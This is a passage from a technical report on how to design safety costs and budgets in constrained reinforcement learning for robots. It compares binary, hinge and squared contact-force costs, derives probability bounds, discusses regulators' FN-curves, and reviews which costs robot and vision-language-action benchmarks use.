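Ray and colleagues' benchmark sets a budget of 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode, the same 0.025 rate that Kim and colleagues use. A policy could meet this budget with 25 violating steps in every episode, or by breaking the rule at every step in 2.5% of episodes and never in the others. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that such a constraint accepts violations in every episode as long as their amount stays within the limit. They consider it often unsuitable where a single collision is unacceptable.

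Even a very low violation rate per step can lead to a violation in nearly every episode. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, therefore distinguish between being safe at each step with high probability and being safe throughout an episode with high probability. A robot with an independent 1% chance of a violation at each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being safe at any given step, but 99.996% of its episodes contain a violation.

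The number of violating steps also differs from the number of crashes. In *Reinforced Imitation*, Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues (2018) trained a wheeled robot to drive to a target using a laser scanner and no map. The cost was 1 for every step in a crashed state, and the robot stayed in that state for four steps on average, so a budget of α allowed about α/4 crashes per episode. They used α = 0.4, which allowed roughly one crash in ten episodes.

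This case weakens the claim that a binary budget needs no trial run. Pfeiffer and colleagues chose 0.4 after testing values from 0 to 0.6 in a simple environment, and they had to know how many steps a crash lasted to interpret that budget. The number of steps depends on the control rate. At 20 commands per second instead of their robot's five, the same crash would last 16 steps, and a budget of 0.4 would allow only one crash in 40 episodes.

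The duration of a contact also depends on the policy. If the robot learned to back away after one step, the same budget would allow four crashes in ten episodes. A designer who wants to limit the number of crashes can charge a cost of 1 only for the first step of each contact. The budget then limits the expected number of crashes at any control rate, but a long, hard press incurs the same cost as a tap.

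### An average of one newton

Limits on averages have a similar gap. An average contact force of 1 N over 1,000 steps could come from a light touch that lasts the whole episode or from a single one-step blow of 1,000 N, since both total 1,000 newton-steps.

How much this matters depends on how far the quantity can rise above its average. Suppose a robot's foot can't slide faster than 4 m/s. With an average limit of 0.2 m/s, it could slide at full speed in at most 5% of steps, which may be tolerable. But a stiff impact can briefly produce a contact force hundreds of times the average. The average constraints that Kim and colleagues use for slip and foot height would therefore be much weaker for collisions.

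Averaging can hide differences between legs as well. A four-legged robot that lifts two feet 14 cm and drags the other two has an average clearance of 7 cm. (The separate gait constraint discourages this, since a dragged foot is on the ground when it should be in the air.)

### Bounds on single episodes

Markov's inequality makes it possible to calculate what a budget guarantees. Let X be a quantity that is never negative, such as an episode's total cost, and let a be any positive number. X is at least a whenever X ≥ a, and at least 0 the rest of the time. Its average must then be at least a times the probability that X ≥ a, so

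P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

For a binary cost, X is the number of violating steps in an episode. This is a whole number, so an episode with any violation has X ≥ 1. If the policy meets a budget of d, then

P(any violation) ≤ d

This bound is useful only if d is less than 1. The benchmark budget of 25 doesn't limit the share of episodes with a violation, but at most a quarter of episodes can have 100 or more violating steps. For rates, Paternain and colleagues prove that if the average violation rate over an episode of n steps is at most δ/n, the episode has no violations with probability at least 1 − δ. To keep violations to 1% of episodes of 1,000 steps, the rate must be at most 1 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times stricter than the benchmark's rate of 0.025.

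For a hinge cost, a single step with an excess of x newtons adds x to the total, so the total is at least x. For a squared hinge cost, the same step adds x². With a budget of d in each case,

P(excess of x or more) ≤ d / x for the hinge cost

P(excess of x or more) ≤ d / x² for the squared hinge cost

The next table compares three budgets for the arm and shelf, with the threshold at 50 N as before. All three limit impacts of 150 N or more, which exceed the threshold by at least 100 N, to 1% of episodes.

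| Peak excess above 50 N | Binary, d = 0.01 | Hinge, d = 1 | Squared hinge, d = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 1% | no limit | no limit |
| 10 N or more | 1% | 10% | no limit |
| 100 N or more | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 N or more | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The binary budget gives the strongest guarantee against slight violations, and the squared hinge budget gives the strongest guarantee against severe impacts. The binary cost is the same for a 60 N blow as for a 6,000 N blow, so the 1% of episodes with a violation could all involve blows of either size.

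Neither graded budget limits how often tiny violations occur. An arm that presses on the shelf with 50.001 N throughout every 1,000-step episode breaks the limit at every step, but its hinge total is exactly 1 per episode, which meets the budget. The squared hinge budget allows constant contact at about 50.3 N.

A binary budget can be converted into a graded one if there is a physical limit on force. If the arm can't push harder than 500 N, each violating step has an excess of at most 450 N, so a binary budget of 0.01 also keeps the average hinge total to 4.5 or less. Converting a graded budget into a binary one requires a minimum violation size. If the force sensor reports whole newtons, every recorded excess is at least 1 N, so a hinge budget of d also limits the average number of recorded violating steps to d.

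### How loose the bounds are

These are worst-case bounds, and most policies do better. Suppose 1% of episodes contain a single one-step violation, and the excess force is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 N. The average hinge total is then 0.5 N per episode, so at most 0.25% of episodes can have an excess of 200 N or more. The true share is 0.018%, about 14 times lower.

The looseness of the binary bound can cost reward. Imagine a policy that violates the limit in 1% of episodes but for 40 steps each time. It meets a target of 1% of episodes, yet its expected cost is 0.4, so a budget of 0.01 rules it out. Chen and colleagues work out how much reward this strictness can lose. If at most a share δ of episodes contains a violation, and an episode has n steps, the expected number of violating steps is at most nδ. The best policy under the episode target therefore also fits a binary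 budget of nδ. Let λ be the ideal multiplier for the stricter budget of δ. Raising the budget from δ to nδ can add at most

λ (n − 1) δ

to the reward, provided that the network can represent any policy. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 9.99λ. The formula shrinks with δ, but a tighter budget can also raise λ.

A designer can avoid the looseness with an episode-level binary cost, because its expected value is exactly the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) considered this cost for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because it was so sparse.

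They used a smoothed cost at each step instead. If the budget is δ and the episode has n steps, their cost amounts to 1 in an unsafe state and

(δ / n) e^(−h)

in a safe one, where h measures how far the robot is inside the safe region. A robot that spends the whole episode right at the edge of that region (h = 0) uses up the entire budget without a single violation. The smoothed cost is never lower than the binary one, so meeting the budget still limits the share of episodes with a violation to δ if there is no discounting. In a squatting task, the humanoid had fewer unsafe episodes than with PPO-Lagrangian and performed about as well. The two methods also update the policy differently, so the smoothing may not be the reason.

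Discounting weakens the guarantee because a violation at the last step adds only γⁿ⁻¹ to the total. The bound becomes

P(any violation) ≤ d / γⁿ⁻¹

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 2.7d for a 100-step episode and about 23,000d for a 1,000-step episode. Mestres and colleagues include a correction of this kind in their proof. They also say that several assumptions of their theory did not hold in the experiments, and that the robots were safer than the theory guaranteed.

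(Another option is to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds d, as *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does. Constraints on the worst episodes are a related approach.)

### Checking that a policy meets its budget

All of these guarantees depend on the policy's true average cost, which an engineer can only estimate from test episodes. A graded budget is much harder to confirm this way than a binary one.

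About 300 test episodes without a violation are enough for an engineer to be 95% confident that at most 1% of episodes contain one, because a policy with a higher violation rate would complete all 300 without a violation less than 5% of the time. The same test confirms, with the same confidence, that the policy meets a budget of 0.01 for the episode-level binary cost.

The same 300 episodes are weak evidence that the robot meets a hinge budget of 1. One episode in 1,000 might contain a total excess of 5,000 newton-steps, which would put the average at 5, and 300 episodes would probably not include it. If 5,000 is the maximum per episode, the engineer has to show that violations occur in at most 1 episode in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 episodes without a violation. If the maximum is unknown, no number of such episodes is enough to show that the robot meets the budget.

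The results of either test also hold only under conditions like those tested. A policy that meets its budget in simulation may exceed it on a real shelf whose edge is stiffer or a centimetre closer.

### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, the binary and hinge costs allow exactly the same policies, as long as they have the same threshold. Neither cost can be negative. If the expected total is zero, Markov's inequality gives

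P(total ≥ a) ≤ 0 / a = 0

for every positive a, so the total must be zero in every episode, apart from events with probability zero. The binary total is zero only if the force never exceeds 50 N, and the same is true of the hinge total. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes the first half of this for a cost that counts violations: an episode's total is zero exactly when no state in it breaks the rule. Chen and colleagues likewise find that the budget and the episode target become equivalent when δ is zero.

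The argument also covers the squared and clipped hinge costs, and any other cost that is zero up to 50 N and positive above it, whatever its unit or scale. Raw force differs because it is positive for every contact. At a budget of zero, it allows the same policies as a binary cost triggered by any contact.

Since the permitted policies are the same, the best achievable reward is also the same. Training may still reach different policies, because the two costs have different gradients and make the multiplier grow at different speeds.

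The equivalence holds only when the budget is zero. A binary budget of 0.001 allows a violation in at most one episode in 1,000, while a hinge budget of 0.001 newton-steps allows one in every episode if the force exceeds the threshold by no more than 0.001 newtons for a single step.

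## How many mild contacts equal one severe impact?

Any budget above zero lets a policy trade one kind of contact for another. An arm that touches the shelf less often can hit it harder and still stay within budget. The cost function sets the exchange rate, which is the number of mild violations it treats as equal to one severe violation.

### Every cost has an exchange rate

A CMDP adds up the costs of all the steps. One step with a large excess force x therefore raises the total by as much as n steps with a small excess y, where

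n = c(x) / c(y)

and c is the cost as a function of the excess above the threshold. If the cost is the excess raised to a power p, one excess of 500 N equals (500/10)ᵖ = 50ᵖ excesses of 10 N.

| Cost | Power p | Excesses of 10 N that equal one of 500 N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 0 | 1 |
| Square root of the excess | ½ | about 7 |
| Hinge | 1 | 50 |
| Squared hinge | 2 | 2,500 |

Designers make a judgement about severity even if they choose a binary cost to avoid doing so. A binary cost sets the exchange rate at 1, which means treating a 550 N blow as no worse than a 60 N one.

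Training cannot change how many mild contacts equal one severe impact, because the Lagrange multiplier scales the costs of all contacts equally. If a robot trained on a binary cost hits too hard, a tighter budget will make violations rarer, but a severe violation will still count the same as a mild one.

The exchange rate between mild and severe contacts also applies to probabilities, because the constraint limits the expected total cost. Under the hinge cost, a 1 in 50 chance of a 500 N excess has the same expected cost as a guaranteed 10 N excess.

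### A long press or an occasional blow

Suppose the threshold is 50 N. Policy M (for mild) presses on the shelf at 60 N for ten steps in every episode. Policy S (for severe) strikes the shelf once, at 550 N, in one episode out of ten, and otherwise doesn't touch it.

| Cost | Expected cost of M | Expected cost of S | Lower cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 10 | 0.1 | S |
| Square root | 31.6 | 2.2 | S |
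| Hinge | 100 | 50 | S |
| Squared hinge | 1,000 | 25,000 | M |

For every severe step under S, there are 100 mild steps under M. S therefore has the higher cost only if the exchange rate is above 100. The exchange rate, 50ᵖ, equals 100 when p = ln 100 / ln 50, or about 1.18.

The hinge cost is below that point, so although it measures force, it rates the policy with the 550 N blows as safer. A hinge budget of 75 would accept S and reject M, while a squared-hinge budget of 5,000 would do the opposite.

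The reversal point also depends on the control rate. Suppose the blow lasts 10 ms and the software records the highest force in each step. If the step shrinks from 50 ms to 10 ms, the half-second press takes 50 steps instead of 10, but the blow still takes one. There are now 500 mild steps for every severe one, and the preference reverses near p = 1.59. A faster controller makes the gentle press look worse even though the physical contact is the same.

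Counting contact steps can even encourage harder impacts. Suppose part of the arm with an effective mass of 8 kg hits the shelf at 1.5 m/s. Stopping it takes an impulse of 12 N·s, however long the stop lasts. A soft stop might exert 60 N for four steps of 0.05 s, while a stiff stop might exert 240 N for one step, so the harder impact gets the lower count.

| Cost | Soft stop, 60 N for four steps | Stiff stop, 240 N for one step |
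| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 4 | 1 |
| Raw force | 240 | 240 |
| Hinge | 40 | 190 |
| Squared hinge | 400 | 36,100 |

Under the per-step binary cost, the soft stop has four times the cost of the stiff one, so training pushes the policy towards stiffness. Counting only the first step of each contact removes that incentive, but it gives the two stops the same cost.

A binary cost also doesn't penalize additional force above the threshold. Suppose a drawer sticks and needs 60 N to close, which is over the threshold, so every successful attempt includes at least one violating step. That step has a cost of 1 whether the arm pushes at 60 N or slams the drawer at 600 N. If slamming finishes the task sooner and earns slightly more reward, it becomes the better policy unless something else, such as a torque limit, rules it out.

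### A graded cost is a sum of binary costs

Every graded cost is a weighted sum of binary costs with different thresholds. Let g(F) be a cost that is zero up to the threshold τ and then rises smoothly with the force F. Adding up its slope from τ to F gives back its value:

g(F) = ∫ g′(u) du, for u from τ to F

The upper limit can move to infinity if the integrand includes a factor that is 1 when F > u and 0 otherwise. That factor is the binary cost with threshold u:

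g(F) = ∫ g′(u) · 1[F > u] du, for u from τ to infinity

Now add up the steps of an episode and average over episodes. Let B(u) be the expected number of steps per episode in which the force exceeds u. The expected total of the graded cost is then

C(π) = ∫ g′(u) B(u) du, for u from τ to infinity

The slope g′(u) is the weight on the binary cost with threshold u.

The hinge cost has a slope of 1 everywhere, so every threshold has the same weight. In the report's first example, the arm hit the shelf at 120 N and then at 60 N. If the thresholds are 1 N apart, starting at 50 N, the 120 N contact exceeds 70 of them and the 60 N contact exceeds 10. These add up to 80, the hinge total calculated earlier.

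| Cost | Weight on the 60 N threshold | Weight on the 550 N threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary at 50 N | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | 20 | 1,000 |
| Clipped hinge, full at 100 N | 0.02 | 0 |

(The binary cost jumps at 50 N instead of rising smoothly, so all its weight sits at that one threshold.)

Choosing the form of a graded cost therefore means choosing how much each force level matters, which can be easier for a designer than choosing an exponent. A hinge cost suits a designer who considers it equally important to prevent forces from crossing 60 N and 550 N, while a squared hinge suits one who considers preventing the 550 N crossing 50 times as important.

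The identity also implies that if one policy has the lower B(u) at every threshold from τ upwards, it has the lower total under every cost that rises with force. The ranking of M and S depends on the cost because their curves cross. M averages 10 steps above any threshold between 50 and 60 N and none above 60 N, while S averages 0.1 steps above every threshold up to 550 N. An engineer can plot B(u) for two trained policies and check for a crossing before choosing an exponent.

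### What squaring does

For a fixed total excess, a convex cost (one whose slope increases) is lowest when the excess is spread evenly, and a concave cost (one whose slope decreases) is lowest when it is concentrated. For example, 500 newton-steps of excess could come from 50 steps of 10 N or one step of 500 N. The hinge cost totals 500 in both cases. The squared hinge totals 5,000 for the 50 steps and 250,000 for the single step, while the square root totals about 158 and 22.

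TACTIC, which moves a manikin with its whole arm, is designed to spread force over a larger area, as people do when they brace and lift with the forearm and upper arm. About 12 times a second, it samples 100 candidate motions, predicts the contact forces over the next 0.2 seconds, and scores each motion partly by the squared excess above a safe force. The score therefore weighs mild contacts against severe ones within a fifth of a second, not across thousands of training episodes.

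Madan and colleagues add two versions of this penalty. One averages the squared excess over the current contacts, and the other averages it over all the force sensors, of which the real arm has 22. The first version can fall when the arm makes additional light contacts. If the arm presses 100 N too hard at one point and touches nothing else, that penalty is 10,000. If the arm also rests lightly against three other points, the penalty falls to 2,500, although the dangerous contact is unchanged. The second version stays at about 455 in both cases, but it is much smaller than the first. Summing the squared excesses, or taking the largest, would avoid this drop.

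TACTIC made fewer unsafe contacts, but the results don't show how hard those contacts were. In a simulated maze that the arm could often cross only by touching obstacles, TACTIC averaged 39 time steps above the safe force, while DreamerV3, a learning method that also uses a predictive model, averaged 82. When rolling the real manikin onto its side, TACTIC averaged 104 such steps and a human expert operating the arm averaged 141, though the expert succeeded in all 20 attempts and TACTIC in only 12.

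These figures count steps, so they weigh mild and severe contacts equally, while the planner's force penalty is quadratic. Counting steps would also make policy S look 100 times safer than policy M. Madan and colleagues did not test the planner with a linear or binary force cost. Part of the improvement comes from a separate rule that forbids motions pressing further into any contact already at or above the limit. In another test, adding this rule cut violations from 84 to 50.

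### Square roots for stability

Taking the square root of each violation has the opposite effect on the exchange rate. Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoloParkour*, where they trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl with a depth camera. They built on CaT, which takes away part of the robot's remaining reward for each violation, but took the square root of the violation first. They report that this makes training less sensitive to extreme values.

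In the earlier CaT example, one extreme reading cut the penalty for a 60 N footfall from 14% of the remaining reward to 3%. With square roots, the penalty starts at 38% (√10/√70, for an excess of 10 N on a scale of 70 N), and the same reading reduces it only to 28%.

The square root also makes mild violations matter more. Ten footfalls at 60 N leave the robot with 21% of its remaining reward under the linear version and less than 1% under the square root.

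(CaT multiplies these losses instead of adding them, so the formula 50ᵖ does not carry over exactly. A footfall at the top of the scale takes away everything, and no finite number of smaller ones quite matches that.)

A low exchange rate is consistent with SoloParkour's formal goal, which limits how often the robot breaks each rule, not by how much. A square-root cost lies between a linear cost and a binary one, so it stays close to that goal while still penalizing smaller violations less. Knee and body collisions still have a binary cost. On most simulated levels, the robot exceeded the reported torque limits less than 4% of the time.

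The goal fits less well with one concern in the paper, that hard impacts could break the robot's 3D-printed shell. For that kind of damage, a severe blow should count for far more than seven mild ones. Chane-Sane and colleagues chose the square root to stabilise training, not to model harm, and they report no comparison without it.

The argument from stability applies to Lagrangian training too. Suppose 1% of episodes contain one violating step, with an exponentially distributed excess. The formula for the relative error of a batch average, applied to 1,000 episodes, gives:

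| Cost | Relative error | Episodes needed to match the binary cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 31% | 1,000 |
| Square root | 36% | about 1,300 |
| Hinge | 45% | about 2,000 |
| Squared hinge | 77% | about 6,000 |

The square root retains some information about severity and is only slightly noisier than the binary cost. The squared hinge needs six times as many episodes because a few severe impacts dominate its average. A designer who wants a high exchange rate must therefore accept a noisier multiplier or collect more data.

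### Where a cap helps

Clipping limits how many mild contacts one severe impact can equal. A clipped hinge cost that reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 N assigns 0.2 to a contact at 60 N, so even the hardest impact equals only five such contacts. Under this cost, policy M has an expected cost of 2 and policy S has an expected cost of 0.1. Above 100 N, the cost stays the same however hard the impact is, a defect it shares with a binary cost that treats 201 N and 500 N alike.

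The problem comes from combining a low cap with a linear cost. Suppose instead that the cost is the squared excess over 50 N, divided by 150² so that it reaches 1 at 200 N, and stays at 1 above that force. One 550 N blow then costs as much as 225 contacts at 60 N. M's expected cost is about 0.04 and S's is still 0.1, so the ranking changes. A faulty reading of 5,050 N adds no more to the total than a 200 N blow.

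This shape assigns the same cost to every force above 200 N. That matters if the harm to the shelf, or to a person's hand, increases between 200 N and 550 N.

### Matching the shape to the harm

Suppose a bowl breaks at 300 N and contact below that force leaves it unharmed. The harm is all-or-nothing, so a binary cost with its threshold at 300 N describes it correctly. The cost should count broken bowls rather than timesteps, since pressing on the fragments does not break the bowl again.

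Usually the designer knows only roughly how strong the bowl is. Let w(u) be the probability density of its breaking force. The chance that a contact of force F breaks it is

P(break) = ∫ w(u) · 1[F > u] du

This is the threshold identity again, with the probability density of the breaking force as the weights. A binary harm therefore becomes a graded cost when the breaking force is uncertain. If the breaking force is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100 N, the cost is exactly the clipped hinge that reaches 1 at 100 N. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the cost is an S-curve, convex at low forces and concave at high forces.

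The formula describes one contact, so summing it over every step overstates the harm. A steady press at 75 N for ten steps would total 5, although the bowl's chance of breaking is still one half. Applying the curve to the episode's peak force gives the right answer, and the peak can be tracked with a running maximum, as in MDPO.

Some damage does accumulate, and an additive cost suits it. Engineers often estimate metal fatigue by adding up the damage from each loading cycle. They assume this damage is proportional to the load raised to a power, commonly about 3 for welded steel. This again means counting contacts rather than steps, since a steady press is one cycle however long it lasts. With a power of 3 applied to the whole force, policy S does about 77 times as much fatigue damage per episode as policy M. Scratching is closer to linear, because under the usual wear law the material lost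 is proportional to force times the distance slid. A suitable cost for scratching would be force times sliding speed, with no threshold.

Other harms should not be traded against each other. Most people would not accept a broken wrist to avoid brushes against a sleeve, however many there were. An additive cost with finite values cannot express this preference if mild contact has any cost at all. If a brush has a cost of ε and a broken wrist a cost of K, more than K/ε brushes outweigh the broken wrist, and a higher exponent only raises that number.

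Within one episode, a high enough exponent keeps mild contacts from adding up to the cost of a severe impact, because the number of steps is limited. Under the squared hinge, 1,000 steps of contact like policy M's total at most 100,000, while a single 550 N blow has a cost of 250,000. But the budget applies to the average over episodes. A policy that delivers the blow once in 1,000 episodes averages 250, while a policy with three mild contact steps per episode averages 300. If the budget is between 250 and 300, the first policy passes and the second fails.

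The simplest solution is to raise the threshold so that mild contact incurs no cost. If mild contact also matters, the designer can give severe contact its own budget, or constrain the peak force or the worst episodes directly.

### How regulators weigh large accidents against small ones

Safety regulators for chemical plants have also had to decide how many small accidents equal one large one, measuring severity in deaths instead of newtons. They use an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. It is the counterpart of B(u), the number of steps on which the force exceeds u.

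*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), fixes one point on such a plot. It treats the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from a group of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an inspectors' guide now withdrawn, extends the point to a line by assuming that an accident with n times as many deaths must be n times rarer.

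The Dutch government chose a steeper line. VROM's *Vierde Nationaal Milieubeleidsplan* (2006), a letter to parliament from the ministry then responsible for planning and the environment, gives each site a guide value of one 10-death accident every 100,000 years. An accident with n times as many deaths must be n² times rarer, because larger accidents disrupt society out of proportion to their size.

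| Deaths | British line, highest yearly frequency | Dutch guide value, highest yearly frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The slopes of the two lines can be compared, but their levels cannot be compared directly, since the British line marks what is intolerable and the Dutch one is a guide that local authorities may exceed if they justify it. On the British line, one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as ten accidents with 10 deaths each, as under a hinge cost. On the Dutch line, it weighs as much as a hundred of the 10-death accidents, as under a squared hinge.

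Neither country has treated its slope as settled. The withdrawn British guide notes that research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and it tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. That number is the sum of the FN-curve over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal weights, so it corresponds to the hinge cost in robot learning. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers the same class of sites, quotes the principle that decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". IPLO's *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan* explains that newer Dutch rules handle the risk to groups differently, by marking out "attention areas" around hazards. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*, the province still keeps a guide value in its own policy.

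A line on an FN-plot also works differently from a weighted sum. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) sets out the objection that the result depends only on a system's worst point and can be inconsistent. In its example, one system has an accident with 10 deaths every 10 years on average, and another has an accident with 100 deaths every 100 years. If the limit is 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths, each system is exactly at its limit. An analyst who treats them as one system and doubles the limit finds the pair at only 55% of it, although the accidents are the same.

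Expected harm does not have this flaw. Each system causes one expected death a year, so together they cause two, which equals the limit. The criticism therefore supports additive costs over separate caps on how often the force may exceed 60 N, 100 N, 200 N and so on. But HSE also notes that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, and it considers some consequences too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. The broken wrist example illustrates the same problem.

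The regulators' slopes can't be used directly as exponents for contact force. Deaths come in equal units, so counting each one the same is a natural starting point, and the dispute is over whether to give large accidents extra weight. Contact force has no similar starting point, because equal forces can do unequal harm. An excess of 500 N may do no more harm than one of 10 N if the arm hits a steel bracket, but far more if it hits a hand. Even someone who wants to weigh every injury equally needs to know which injuries occur at which force, and that relation, rather than an attitude to large accidents, determines most of the cost's shape.

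## Which costs do robot benchmarks use, and do they rank policies differently?

Most robot safety benchmarks use binary costs, and few measure force. The best evidence on rankings comes from SafeVLA-Bench, which scores each episode both as pass/fail and by severity. On tabletop tasks, the two scores rank policies in nearly the same order. The rankings differ more on kitchen tasks, but mainly because the pass/fail score also covers rules unrelated to force.

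### Benchmarks for driving and walking

Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, has 18 environments with safety constraints. The robot has to avoid marked zones, pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The experiments combine all of these into one binary cost with one budget, used for both training and evaluation.

Different kinds of accident therefore count equally, as do contacts of different force. Knocking over a vase adds the same cost as driving over the edge of a zone. Ray and colleagues defend adding up costs by arguing that equal sums typically mean equal risk, but this is doubtful when one contact is a scrape and the other a crash.

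Rankings can differ even under a single binary cost. Ray and colleagues compare PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an older relative of PPO. They measure how far the final policy exceeds the cost budget and how much cost the robot incurs throughout training, both relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds the budget by slightly less (0.018 against 0.026) but incurs slightly more cost during training (0.265 against 0.245). With three training runs per environment, both gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

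*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, including a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. In one version of the hand task, the cost is 1 whenever a certain finger joint is more than 10° from its centre, although the joint can physically move 20°. Another version checks three joints, and the cost is 1 whether one, two or all three are out of range.

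The paper describes the cost in its speed-limit tasks as the robot's speed, which would make it graded, but the paper's results fit a binary cost better. On a four-legged robot, unconstrained PPO had a cost of 38.33 times the budget of 25, or about 958 per episode, which is just under 1 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps. The speed limit for this robot is 2.62 m/s, according to Tomilin and colleagues. If the cost at each step were the robot's speed, a robot that exceeded the limit for most of the episode would have had a total well above 2,000.

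CRAX, the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, mixes several forms of cost:

| Task | Unsafe behaviour | Form of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, Push | Touching a solid obstacle | Binary, added over obstacles |
| Goal, Push | Entering a round zone | Graded by depth inside the zone |
| Goal, Push | Entering a square zone | Binary |
| Circle | Leaving the arena or entering a hazard | Binary for leaving, plus a hazard cost |
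| Velocity | Going too fast | Binary by default, hinge as an option |
| Height | Rising above a ceiling | Hinge |
| Pathway | Putting a foot in a zone | Square of the depth, plus a cost for falling |
| Reach | Arm overlapping a zone | Binary, added over zones |
| Lift | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | Binary, added over feet |

None of these costs is based on force. The hardest level of Goal has both round and square zones, so the robot incurs almost no cost for crossing the edge of one and the full cost for crossing the edge of the other.

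All eight tasks have a budget of 25, which is much easier to meet on some than on others. At the easiest level, unconstrained PPO finished within budget on two tasks, Height and Pathway, which use the hinge cost and the squared cost. None of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked during training ever exceeded the budget on either task, so staying within it did not distinguish between them. SAC, another unconstrained algorithm, did exceed the budget on Height. But a budget of 25 has no natural meaning for a hinge or squared cost, and a designer who reuses one from a binary task may end up with a constraint that rarely matters.

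### Benchmarks for vision-language-action policies

Benchmarks for VLA policies cover the kind of contact a household robot makes. Fan and colleagues describe the safety signals in several of them:

| Benchmark | Safety signal | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeVLA | Total cost of violations in its own household environment | Training with constrained reinforcement learning |
| VLA-Arena | A cost added up over the episode, from safety rules written into each task | Evaluation |
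| ForesightSafety-VLA | Total safety cost, normalised | Evaluation |
| SafeManip | A yes-or-no verdict on each safety rule | Evaluation |
| ManiSkill-HAB | A ceiling of several kilonewtons on total collision force | Evaluation |
| OopsieVerse | Damage to each object, as a health score from 0 to 100 | Evaluation |

ManiSkill-HAB measures force but reduces it to pass or fail by capping the total. Such a cap, like a budget on average force, does not distinguish long, gentle contact from a few hard impacts.

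OopsieVerse comes closest to matching the cost to the harm. Its simulator add-on converts contact forces into mechanical damage and tracks damage from heat and liquids, all of which lowers an object's health score. The designers set the damage parameters by hand for each object, so the same blow can ruin a wine glass but leave a steel pan undamaged.

The benchmark then counts an episode as a safe completion only if the robot finishes the task and every object's health stays above 95. Suppose all objects start at 100. If one plate drops to 94, the episode fails, just as it would if the plate dropped to 0. If ten plates each drop to 96, the episode passes, although the total damage is 40 points, compared with 6 for the single plate that dropped to 94. The headline rate therefore omits the information about severity in the health scores.

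An advantage of the pass mark over a force threshold is that a designer who sets it at 95 is choosing how much damage to accept, and the hand-set parameters determine the corresponding force for each object. But someone has to choose those parameters and build the damage model into the simulator. SafeVLA-Bench avoids this by using only quantities that the simulator already reports.

A binary collision flag is at the other extreme. Fan and colleagues recorded one for comparison with OmniGuide, an earlier work. The flag is 1 if the arm touches furniture with more than 0.5 N of force. They left it out of their safety scores because contact-heavy tasks trigger it too often for it to be informative.

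### A graded forecast of a binary event

*SafeDojo* trains VLA policies on a cost graded by the probability of contact instead of by force. The policy practises in a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action. A small network predicts the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each control step. The cost of an episode is the average of the 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2.

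*SafeDojo* compares 16 attempts from the same starting point and rewards those with below-average cost. The cost uses predicted probabilities, which nearly always differ a little between attempts, so the policy gets a signal even if all 16 attempts collide or none does.

The probabilities don't measure how hard the contact is, and a short contact can fit within the budget. If the network predicts contact with probability 1 in three of the 16 steps and 0 in the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. This is under the budget of 0.2 even if the robot hits the obstacle with a force of 500 N.

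The evaluation is stricter than the budget because an episode counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision. In the easier setting of SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles, *SafeDojo* had a safe success rate 8.25 percentage points higher than the best alternative. The alternatives, which included SafeVLA, differed from it in much more than the cost, so the gain cannot be attributed to the graded forecast.

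### Pass/fail and severity on the same episodes

Fan and colleagues tested 24 VLA policies on existing tasks from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, without retraining them. Three of the policies ran on both, which gives 27 sets of results and 22,500 episodes. Eight safety rules apply wherever they make sense for the task:

| Rule | Limit | Severe level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm against furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
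| Held object against furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Peak force between any two bodies | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 30° |
| Slip of a held object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
| Arm touching itself | Any contact | Any contact |

An episode passes if it breaks none of the rules that apply, whatever the size of the violation.

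The Violation Severity Index is calculated from the same episodes using the clipped hinge described earlier, which runs from 0 at the limit to 1 at the severe level. Each episode's score is that of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none. The index is the average score over all episodes, so it equals the share of unsafe episodes times their average severity.

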